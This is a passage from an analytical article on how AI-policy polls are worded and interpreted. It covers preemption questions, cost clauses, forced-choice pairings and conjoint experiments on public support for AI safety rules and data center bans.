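The 71% and the 35% may reflect the same opinions, because TechNet asked whether people preferred one policy or fifty, not whether states should lose the power to add rules. In a later Demand Progress question, 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not exceed, and 53% wanted a national minimum that states could add to. TechNet's question did not offer the second option. If all of the 34% chose "a single national development policy", just over half of everyone else would also have to choose it to reach 71%.

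YouGov asked its own question independently of any campaign, and 30% of respondents weren't sure. Support for preemption was almost the same as in the Demand Progress poll, but opposition was 16 points lower. Demand Progress's respondents had answered five other questions before the one on state laws, including whether they trusted tech companies and whether those companies had too much influence. Those questions may have pushed undecided people toward opposition, although the poll's sample of likely voters could also explain some of the difference. The Institute for Family Studies found only 19% support when it asked about preemption in a military spending bill. Some respondents may have objected to putting an AI provision in that bill rather than to preemption itself.

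TechNet repeated its question after twelve others, which were mostly about the drawbacks of having many state laws, though one mentioned the argument that federal regulation is too slow. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. In TechNet's June survey, the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), it had risen from 71% to 76%. That is a small effect for so many arguments, which suggests that the original pair of answer options accounted for most of the support. TechNet nevertheless led its November announcement with the 75%. It also reported that 68% thought states should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement they had agreed with was about "national security standards".

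Headlines from opponents of preemption need the same careful reading. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reports that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose preemption, after being told that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill. On the earlier question, which did not mention Trump, 57% of Democrats had sided with the states. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but only 59% opposed the provision itself. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% and 63% of respondents in two congressional districts opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk, a description that supporters of a national standard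 would dispute.

Even a question with more options leaves room for interpretation. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 20% would let states set their own AI rules, 16% would not let states regulate AI, and 50% would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would accept federal law replacing state law. In an earlier poll, Demand Progress asked more directly what should happen once a federal standard exists. It found that 56% thought it would still make sense for states to add rules, while 31% would stop them. If that result holds in polls not run by opponents of preemption, many of the 50% want Congress to act without taking away states' power to go further.

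## Questions that attach a cost

The simplest way to add a drawback to a principle item is with a clause beginning "even if", making it an *"even if" item*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one item without a drawback and one "even if" item. In the first, 91% of American adults said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems. In the second, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

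In the value-and-cost model, the clause introduces a cost *c* of unstated size, so each respondent has to guess how much slower AI would become and what that would mean for them.

A survey question that states even a vague cost gives better evidence about a trade-off than one that states none. In April 2025 the research program AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people in six countries. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) concludes that citizens oppose letting innovation proceed unchecked. Respondents picked three aspects of life that regulation should protect and rated six statements about how it should work. Human rights ranked above innovation among the aspects, but AlgoSoc did not ask how much innovation people would give up to protect human rights.

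### Fathom's twenty principles

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, designed a survey to compare answers with and without costs. The public affairs firm Forbes Tate Partners ran it online with 2,036 people from January 29 to February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated how important each of twenty principles was for a good future with AI, then rated principles with costs attached, and finally chose between competing positions. The results were much closer when respondents had to choose.

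Child safety came first in the opening ratings, followed by accountability for harm that AI causes, verifiable standards, and supporting human reasoning rather than replacing it. Fathom's *AI Governance* says that 90% rated child safety "very important", while Axios reports that 90% called it "important" for someone to verify that AI products for children are safe before use. Fathom's version is probably exact, because its article also gives "very important" figures for less popular principles, such as 43% for community input in AI decisions and 36% for public AI infrastructure. The 54-point gap between child safety and public AI infrastructure shows that respondents were not giving everything the top rating.

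When the questions stated downsides, 86% still rated trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Fathom concludes that support "barely moved".

However, its article doesn't show how much support changed, because it gives no figures for the same two principles without the costs stated. The 90% for child safety can't serve as a baseline either, because it concerns a different principle and counts only "very important" answers. The 86% and 87% are for "total importance", which evidently includes weaker answers too.

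Combining "important" and "very important" answers into one total could hide much of a cost's effect. Suppose people call a principle important if its value minus its cost is above 0, and very important if the difference is above 1. If value is normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, 88% call the principle important when it has no cost, including 58% who call it very important. A cost of 0.2 lowers the total by only four points, to 84%, but lowers the "very important" share by eight, to 50%. Fathom could therefore have found stable totals while many people became less enthusiastic.

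The same people also rated the principles twice, first without costs and then with them. Someone who has just called verification important may not want to reverse that answer a few minutes later. Giving each version to a different random group would have avoided this problem.

The clause about liability is an odd choice of cost because it mostly restates the principle. Holding companies accountable for harm largely means making them liable for it, and some respondents may even have seen that as a benefit. Axios says other items in this stage mentioned costs to taxpayers, which would be a harder test, but neither Axios nor Fathom's article gives the results for those items.

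Fathom has an interest in the findings, since it wants independent experts to have a formal role in overseeing AI. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* presented them as state lawmakers were considering independent verification of AI products. (Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.)

### Keeping safety rules at the price of speed

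In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Gallup offered two options and stated a drawback of each. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% weren't sure. SCSP is a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats chose the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

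The wording may still have increased support for the rules. "Maintain" implies that they already exist, which would appeal to anyone who prefers to leave things as they are. The alternative, developing AI as fast as possible, was extreme, and there was no middle option. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind, while 80% would keep rules even if that slowed development. The questions differ in other ways too, so the mention of slower development may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that some people who support rules in general hesitate when they see a drawback, although more of them may have become unsure than chosen speed.

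Quinnipiac's 86% has no exact counterpart from a question without a cost either. The nearest is in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. Given the two polls' margins of error, a gap of more than four points could occur by chance, so the three-point difference is not evidence of a drop in support. It also isn't good evidence that support held steady when the cost was stated, because news of AI security incidents over the summer could have raised support by September and hidden the cost's effect.

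### Why the cost changes so few answers

One possibility is that support is firm, because people value safety more than the speed they would lose. Gallup's survey provides some evidence for this. In it, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules at the expense of speed, so at least 59% must have called the lead important and still chosen the rules. However, respondents weren't told in the question about safety rules that slower development would mean losing the lead, and some may have assumed that America could slow down and stay ahead.

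Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. Most respondents still favored the rules when the question stated a fairly serious cost, which is hard to explain if nobody took the costs in these questions seriously.

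Another possibility is that many people don't regard slower development as a cost. When Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The clause in the safety-standards question described something this 77% already wanted, so their *c* in the model is zero or negative.

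The other 23% are more informative, since they had not asked for a slowdown. Even if everyone in the 77% supported the standards, another 9% of the sample must have supported them to reach 86%. So at least 39% of this group accepted slower development for the sake of safety standards. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 77% may have opposed the standards.

A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from this that "it will slow AI down" is a weak argument against safety standards. But the result doesn't show what people would give up for safety, because most respondents were not giving up anything they wanted. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of the same 1,202 respondents put safety before innovation. That finding has the same limitation if respondents think of innovation as something technology companies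 want.

### Costs that seem to fall on companies

People may also accept a cost because they expect somebody else to pay it, and research on environmental policy shows that this can strongly affect support. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) asked a probability sample of 1,817 American adults about four ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from power plants: limiting each plant's emissions rate, taxing the plants, making them trade pollution permits, or taxing consumers' electricity. The questions held the reduction in pollution constant, so people weren't choosing the option they thought would clean the air most.

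Respondents preferred the limit on emissions and especially disliked the consumer tax. They wanted the strictest targets under a limit and the weakest under a consumer tax. Jiang and colleagues trace these preferences to what people expected to pay. Respondents thought a limit would raise their electricity bills less than the other policies would, but the 292 environmental economists in a separate survey did not share this belief.

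To test whether this belief affected support, the researchers showed a randomly chosen group a video explaining how companies pass costs on to customers. Support for taxes on producers and support for taxes on consumers became more similar. The video changed people's understanding of who would pay, not what either policy would do.

An independent safety standard for AI companies is like the limit on power plants, in that companies have to comply and the survey question doesn't mention any cost to respondents. Respondents may be overlooking higher prices they would eventually pay, in which case support for a real standard could fall once prices rose. But unlike with electricity, many people use AI for free or hardly use it, and they could be right to expect others to pay most of the cost.

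Under the model, a poll can't distinguish firm support for a safety standard from weak support for one that seems to cost almost nothing. For example, people in one population might value a standard at $123 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and guess that slower development would cost them $15. If all three figures were a tenth as large in a second population, the poll would find the same level of support.

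| Average value of the standard | Guessed cost of slower AI | Support with no cost | Support with "even if it slows AI" | Support at a stated cost of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $123 | $15 | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| $12.30 | $1.50 | 89% | 86% | 4% |

The two publics give the same answers until a question states the amount of the cost. Support changes by only three points in both because the cost people guess is small compared with how much their values vary, not because they value safety highly.

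### Whether "even if" hints at the answer

The phrase "even if" may itself encourage support. People usually say it before something that they think shouldn't change the conclusion, as in "we should go even if it rains". A respondent with no strong view might take it as a hint that slower development is worth accepting. In the model, the hint would add to *b*, the push that the question format gives toward a favorable answer. If the hint's effect were as large as the perceived cost, the two would cancel out and support wouldn't change.

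Both options in Gallup's question contain an "even if" clause, so any hints from the phrase should roughly balance. Respondents still preferred the rules by 71 points, and only 9% chose speed, the same share that opposed safety standards in Quinnipiac's one-sided question. FLI avoided "even if" by making slower progress an argument in the opposing statement, and 77% still chose human control. Hints in the wording could add some points to these results but are unlikely to account for the majorities.

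### Varying the size of the cost and who pays

A pollster could separate these explanations by asking randomly assigned groups about the same safety rule with different stated costs. The rule might require independent testing of the most powerful AI systems before release. One group would read no cost. Three groups would read that the rule costs AI companies $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion a year. Three more would read that it costs each adult the equivalent amount in higher prices, which is about $4, $37 or $370 a year for roughly 270 million adults in the United States.

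Within each group that sees a cost, a random half would get the "even if" wording. The other half would read the cost in a plain sentence of its own, such as "The rule would cost AI companies $10 billion a year." The explanations predict different results:

| If the main reason for stable support is that... | Raising the cost to companies | Raising the cost to respondents | Replacing "even if" with a plain sentence |
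|---|---|---|---|
| people value safety highly | Little change | Little change except at high prices | Little change |
| people expect others to pay | Little change | Support falls even at low prices | Little change |
| "even if" hints at the answer | Depends on how people see the cost | Depends on how people see the cost | Support falls |

The results could show a mixture, such as firm support among half the public and a weaker preference among the rest. Telling another group that companies would pass their costs on to customers would show whether people who accept a large bill for companies have considered who would pay it. The amounts would also help to measure *v*, because in the model the price to respondents at which support falls to 50% equals the average value of the rule, after allowing for any effect of the question format.

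To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 86% to 76% between two groups, a pollster running such an experiment needs about 240 people in each group, or roughly 1,700 across all seven. Detecting a fall to 81% takes about 860 people in each group, or 6,000 in total. Weighting would raise these numbers. Fathom's sample of 2,036 might therefore have been large enough to detect a ten-point fall, but not a five-point one.

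No AI survey appears to have randomly varied both the size of a safety rule's cost and who bears it. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would regulate, and whether the rules would be national or international. It didn't vary how much a safety rule would reduce innovation.

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, gave people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States information about the costs and benefits of automation. This affected how people judged a company's decision to automate, but their preferences about government policy were "relatively fixed". That is some evidence that opinions about policy can hold steady when people learn about trade-offs. But the trade-offs were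 those of automation, such as lower prices and lost jobs, and the policies were meant to help workers, so the experiment doesn't show what costs people would accept for a rule that makes AI safer.

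## Forced choices and the alternative on offer

A question with an "even if" clause is still about a single policy. A *forced choice* makes respondents pick between two or more stated positions, so it shows which one they rank first. It doesn't show how strongly they prefer that position or whether they approve of any of the options.

In the value-and-cost model, someone picks option A over option B if A's value minus its cost is higher than B's. Someone whose net values for A and B are 5 and −5 gives the same answer as someone whose net values are 5 and 4.9, or −4 and −5. The last person dislikes both options but would still count toward a headline about support for A.

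Asking about each policy separately has the opposite weakness, because the answers don't show which policy people would choose if they support more than one. A survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety. At least a third must therefore have supported both.

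### Guardrails, a ban or no regulation

In its June 2026 survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute compared three policies for advanced AI, two at a time. "No regulation" would put no new requirements on developers. "Regulatory guardrails" would make safety and security measures mandatory for the most advanced models. A "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves they would be safe. The survey used the same method to compare three policies on data centers in the respondent's own community.

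| Pairing | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI** | | | |
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | Guardrails, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| **Local data centers** | | | |
| Allow with AI guardrails or with no AI rules | Guardrails, 73% | No AI rules, 6% | 20% |
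| Allow with AI guardrails or don't allow | Guardrails, 47% | Don't allow, 38% | 15% |
| Don't allow or allow with no AI rules | Don't allow, 57% | No AI rules, 21% | 22% |

On advanced AI, respondents as a group prefer guardrails to both the ban and no regulation, and prefer the ban to no regulation. This ranking is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Majorities don't always produce a consistent ranking, even when every individual has one. Suppose a third of voters prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Another third like the ban best and guardrails least, and the rest like no regulation best and the ban least. Guardrails would then beat the ban, the ban would beat no regulation, and no regulation would beat guardrails, each by two to one. A pollster could make any of the three policies look like the winner by choosing which pairing to publish. The Marquis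 de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The real results contain no cycle, and guardrails beat every alternative head to head, which makes them a *Condorcet winner*.

In the survey, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban over guardrails. So at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the 63%, chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Apart from sampling error, this would hold even if different random groups answered the two questions. The AI Policy Institute itself reads the 63% mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, though someone could still quote it as support for a ban.

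More than 21% might accept a ban, because people who prefer guardrails may consider a temporary ban a good second choice. Majorities supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey and in YouGov's 2023 polls, which did not offer a rival policy.

No question offered all three policies at once, but the pairings allow an estimate of how people would have chosen. Guardrails are stricter than no regulation and milder than a ban, so suppose that nobody ranks them last. Anyone who picks the ban over guardrails must then like the ban best, and anyone who picks no regulation over guardrails must like no regulation best. Excluding people who weren't sure, about 24% would choose the ban, 9% no regulation and 67% guardrails. The estimate for the ban is fairly close to the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems for now.

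### One data center ban, two results

The ban on local data centers had the same wording in both of its pairings. It drew 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails. That 19-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The pairing with guardrails gave a less certain result. Guardrails led by 9 points, but a lead of up to about 8 could arise by chance, given the survey's margin of error. Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%.

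If we again assume that nobody ranks guardrails last, about 48% of people would choose data centers with guardrails in a three-way question, 45% would choose no data centers, and 8% would choose data centers without AI rules. By this estimate, about six in ten of those who chose the data center ban over data centers without AI rules would still prefer the ban if guardrails were an option, compared with about three in ten for the ban on more powerful AI.

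The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that guardrails turn majority opposition into "majority support". But support with guardrails was 47% of voters, which is a majority (55%) only among those who picked a side. The press release also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a question whose two options both allowed a data center, so respondents could refuse one only by answering "not sure". When refusing was an option, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the data center.

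Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found an even bigger effect of this kind. Its *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to an argument for data centers that mentioned countries like China. The reply that construction should protect consumers and the environment, and that technology companies should pay their fair share, led the argument by 44 points. The reply that construction should be slowed or stopped led by only 4. A politician's idea of how popular data centers are could depend heavily on which result they saw.

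Support can also look different when a question offers no alternative policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% of adult citizens opposed a data center near their home. That is close to the 57% who chose a ban over unregulated data centers. Perhaps people who are given no details about a data center imagine one without special rules, but the two samples and questions differ too much to be sure.

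### Child safety and work

In Fathom's survey, 90% of respondents called child safety "very important". One of the choices at the end, also on child safety, was between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with ongoing monitoring. Fathom's summary describes the public as "split" on this choice but gives no percentages.

These results are consistent. Suppose 45% chose faster deployment. Only 10% had rated child safety less than very important, so at least 35% of respondents must have rated it very important and still chosen faster deployment. They may not have been putting speed ahead of children, because monitoring is a safety measure too. Some may have thought that problems with AI products mostly appear once children start using them.

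Axios reports that the 90% were endorsing verification before use. If so, the contrast is even sharper, because many people supported verification when it was the only policy offered but did not choose it when they saw another way to protect children.

Safety did better in Britain, where the alternative was economic opportunity. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, reports six choices between the two, and the public chose safety every time, including on child safety. The two countries may differ, but caring about children gave British respondents less reason to choose economic opportunity than it gave Americans to choose monitoring.

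The choices Fathom offered about work produced wider margins. Respondents chose ensuring that work keeps its meaning and provides economic security over letting market forces decide (66% to 23%), and active support for workers over market adaptation (59% to 32%). Fathom concludes that the public "decisively rejects" leaving the transition to the market.

That fairly describes which side won, but the losing side didn't necessarily oppose helping workers. In the same survey, 84% supported retraining programs. If 32% chose market adaptation, at least half of them (16% of all respondents) must also have supported retraining. They may want to leave most of the adjustment to the market, with some help for people who lose their jobs.

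The choices also don't show which kind of help people want most. Every workforce policy in the survey had majority support, including a public fund to share wealth from AI (71%). At least 55% must have supported both the fund and retraining. A government with money for only one of them would need a survey that made people choose between the two.

### How the author of a question can decide the result

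The easiest way to make a policy win a forced-choice question is to pair it with a weak alternative. Readers can check for this by asking whether the policy's critics would defend that alternative.

Many critics of AI mandates would not defend the "no regulation" option in the AI Policy Institute survey. It puts "all responsibility for illegal activity" on users, so someone who opposes new rules but wants companies to be liable for harm would have to reject it. Something close to this option could happen, since blocking state laws without passing a federal one would leave developers with few rules specific to AI. But it is probably the least popular alternative to guardrails that the survey could have offered. Guardrails led no regulation by 70 points, while required government review led voluntary review by 43.

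The AI Policy Institute says that most of its forced choices set each option against its "strongest objection", but none of the six pairings on AI and data centers does. The guardrails options don't mention slower innovation, compliance costs or China, although several other questions in the survey do. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that guardrails also beat no regulation by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races, and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts. These results make the win over no regulation more credible, but a win over a stronger alternative would be more informative.

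A question can also present a *false dilemma* by making people choose between options they could have together. The same survey asked voters which goal they prioritize more in AI policy. Seventy-one percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public. But many people want developers to have that freedom because they think it preserves America's advantage. The AI Policy Institute later lists this result as support for a measure to "keep AI from U.S. adversaries", leaving out both the strategic advantage and the alternative respondents were offered.

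A forced choice is a false dilemma if one law could do both things, or if two governments could each do one. Regulators could require companies to verify children's products before launch and monitor them afterward, as they do with medicines. Local governments usually decide whether to allow data centers to be built, while Congress or a state decides how to regulate AI. A voter might want strict rules for AI everywhere and no data center nearby, but no answer option combined the two.

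The 19-point difference is harder to interpret because allowing data centers "with no AI-specific regulation" also meant having no new rules for AI systems themselves. Some of the 57% may have wanted AI regulation rather than opposed a data center. A cleaner survey design would be to tell respondents that the same AI rules apply either way, then ask whether the community should allow the data center.

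A forced choice may also leave out the most popular position. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A voter with that view could choose guardrails over a ban, but guardrails might not slow development at all. Pollsters can test for this problem by offering a random half of the sample an intermediate option and measuring how much support each side loses. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offered a neutral option in a question about new local data centers last spring, 30% chose it, while 49% opposed the centers and 21% supported them.

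A large "not sure" share can be a sign of the same problem. In both sets of pairings, it was highest when guardrails were not an option: 19% on AI, compared with 13% and 14% in the other pairings, and 22% on data centers, compared with 15% and 20%. Some people who wanted guardrails may have refused to choose between the extremes, but the differences are small and nobody asked respondents why they were unsure.

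Finally, an option can win because of only one of its parts. The AI guardrails option includes general safety and security requirements and measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A voter might choose the option for its bioweapons measures and care little about the rest, so the 78% can't count as support for each part.

The data center guardrails combine even more policies, which could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Electricity prices aren't on the list, even though the Annenberg Public Policy Center cites energy costs among the concerns of communities near data centers. Voters may have cared more about AI than about their electricity bills, or they may have assumed that "guardrails" would cover those bills too. The help for workers may also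 have won over more opponents than the safety rules did.

To find out which protections reduce support for the ban, a pollster could randomly assign people to four groups and offer each a data center with different terms: safety rules only, job protections only, both, or a limit on how much it adds to local electricity bills. If support for the ban fell to 38% only in the two groups offered job protections, it would be wrong to attribute the drop to AI safety.

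## Conjoint experiments on AI rules

A *conjoint experiment* tests which parts of a proposal win support. Respondents choose between two proposals, usually several times, and a computer picks the features of each proposal at random. One survey can then measure the effect of every feature, whereas a split-ballot experiment, which offers different packages to random groups, would need new groups for each feature.

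The method first became popular in marketing, for studying how people choose between products. Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto brought it into wide use in political science with *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), which showed how to estimate these effects without assuming anything about how people weigh features.

### From random proposals to percentages

The researcher lists the features of a proposal and the possible versions of each, called *levels*. For example, a proposal for regulating AI might aim for safety or innovation, and the regulator might be the government or technology firms. A computer creates two proposals by drawing a level at random for each feature, shows them side by side, and asks the respondent to pick one. The researcher counts how often respondents chose proposals with each level.

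Here are invented results for 1,000 people who each compare one pair, which makes 2,000 proposals in all:

| Level | Proposals shown | Proposals chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: safety | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |
| Aim: innovation | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |
| Regulator: government | 1,000 | 515 | 51.5% |
| Regulator: technology firms | 1,000 | 485 | 48.5% |

The last column is the *marginal mean*, the share of proposals with a given level that people chose, averaged over all the other features. If *Y* is 1 when a respondent chooses a proposal and 0 otherwise, and *X* is the proposal's aim, then:

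- MM(safety) = E[*Y* | *X* = safety] = 560/1,000 = 56%

The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is how much the chance of being chosen changes when one level replaces another. In a design like this one, it is the difference between two marginal means:

- AMCE(safety instead of innovation) = 56% − 44% = 12 percentage points

This difference is a causal effect because the computer assigned the aims at random. Safety and innovation proposals therefore differ in other respects only by chance.

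The 56% and 44% figures understate how often safety beats innovation in a direct comparison, because both proposals have the same aim in half of the pairs. When both aim at safety, one wins and the other loses, whatever the respondent thinks of safety. In the example, 250 pairs contain two safety proposals, which account for 250 of safety's 560 wins. The other 310 wins come from the 500 pairs in which safety faced innovation, so safety won 62% of those.

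### Safety and innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They conducted it in December 2025. Each proposal had three features:

- its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
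- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would regulate AI at either the national or the international level

Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals about AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, with the areas in random order. Before each set, they read a short description of the benefits and risks of AI in that area. For every pair, they chose one proposal and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

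Across all countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Putting governments instead of firms in charge raised it by 2.9 points, as did making the rules international instead of national. The effect of safety was similar across subjects, at 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare. The preference for government was close to zero in the workplace, where firms already run most of the systems. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points.

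Earlier in the survey, respondents had rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The table shows each country's average rating next to the three effects, which are in percentage points. A negative effect means people preferred the opposite level.

| Country | "AI requires regulation" | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
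| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5.6 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

Average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above the midpoint of 4 in every country, but it is a poor guide to what people wanted regulation to do. Chinese respondents agreed most but had the smallest preference for safety. Germans agreed slightly less than Americans but had a larger preference for safety. The item is a one-sided agree/disagree statement, so yes-saying may have raised the ratings. Even respondents who sincerely chose "strongly agree" could have wanted regulation that promotes the industry.

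The safety effects in China and India are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although both are when Lundgren and Tallberg leave out the survey weights. Chinese respondents clearly preferred government over firms and national over international rules, so they weren't simply clicking at random.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches to AI governance often don't match public preferences, especially the American emphasis on innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility. The evidence from American respondents is strong on innovation but weaker on self-regulation, where they had a 3-point preference for government. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. The pooled preference for government would also fall from 2.9 points to about 1.6 if China were excluded.

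Left-right ideology made little difference to these preferences, but people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity favored safety more strongly. In an analysis they had not planned, Lundgren and Tallberg also compared highly educated, high-income professionals and managers with people who had none of these traits. The advantage of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the advantage of government was 8.6 points larger.

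### How big is a 12-point advantage?

An effect of 12.5 points implies marginal means of about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, much like the invented example. However, the survey software never paired identical proposals. Three two-level features make eight possible proposals, so each could be paired with seven others, three of which had the same aim. Two proposals therefore shared an aim 43% of the time, not half. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 69% in the United Kingdom, 65% in the United States and 51% in China.

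These are clear majorities in most countries, but they are well below the eight or nine in ten who endorse safety principles in polls, and below the 80% of Americans who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey. In the conjoint, respondents also weighed other features, so someone who cares mainly about keeping governments out of AI might choose an innovation proposal from technology firms over a safety proposal from the government.

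The differences look even smaller in the ratings. A safety proposal averaged only 0.2 points more than an innovation proposal on the seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the best-liked combination (safety, government, international) would average 4.8 and the least-liked (innovation, firms, national) 4.5, so even the least-liked is on the favorable side of neutral. In a forced choice, even a slight preference counts as a full vote. It's also possible that many people had strong preferences in opposite directions, which would mostly cancel out in an average.

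### Answers that don't match preferences

Comparing two tables of features is harder than answering an ordinary poll question, and people make more mistakes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured these mistakes by repeating eight published conjoint studies with new American respondents. After five comparisons, each person saw the first one again with the left and right proposals swapped. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time, with a range of 73% to 81% across the eight studies. Random choice would have produced 50%. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

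In a separate test, respondents answered conjoint and ordinary questions on similar subjects, then answered them again about a week later. They repeated 80% of their conjoint choices and 87% to 97% of their ordinary answers.

Clayton and colleagues model this as a probability τ that a person's answer is the opposite of their real preference. Two answers to the same question match if neither is wrong or both are:

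- share who answer consistently = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Consistency of 77% implies that about 13% of answers are wrong. Such errors move every marginal mean toward 50%. If 70% of real preferences favor safety and 13% of answers are wrong, the survey will find 0.87 × 70% + 0.13 × 30%, or about 65%. An AMCE shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2τ, so dividing by that factor recovers the original:

- corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

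Lundgren and Tallberg did not deliberately repeat any comparisons, so τ is unknown for their survey. If 77% of repeated answers matched, the correction would raise safety's 12.5-point advantage to 17 points, and its share of contests with innovation from 61% to 65%. The lowest and highest figures from the eight studies give advantages between 16 and 18 points. The true error rate could be lower than these figures imply, because proposals with three features are easy to compare. It could also be higher, because 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check, while Clayton and colleagues had excluded people who failed theirs. Respondents also picked the proposal on the left 56% of the time, which suggests some careless answering but does not favor safety or innovation.

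Lundgren and Tallberg could probably estimate τ from the data they already have. Their design allows only 28 different pairs, so if the software drew each pair independently, about 4,000 respondents would have seen the same pair twice within one subject.

The correction assumes that everyone has a real preference about every pair. The same 77% would also fit Philip Converse's model of public opinion, in which some people have firm views and the rest answer at random. Under that model, 54% of people would always be consistent and 46% would answer at random. People with firm views would choose safety over innovation 70% of the time, and the others would have no preference to recover. Either way, random answers make the public look more evenly divided than it is. Yes-saying makes the public look less divided over a popular principle than it is, so an agree/disagree poll and a conjoint can err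 in opposite directions on the same issue.

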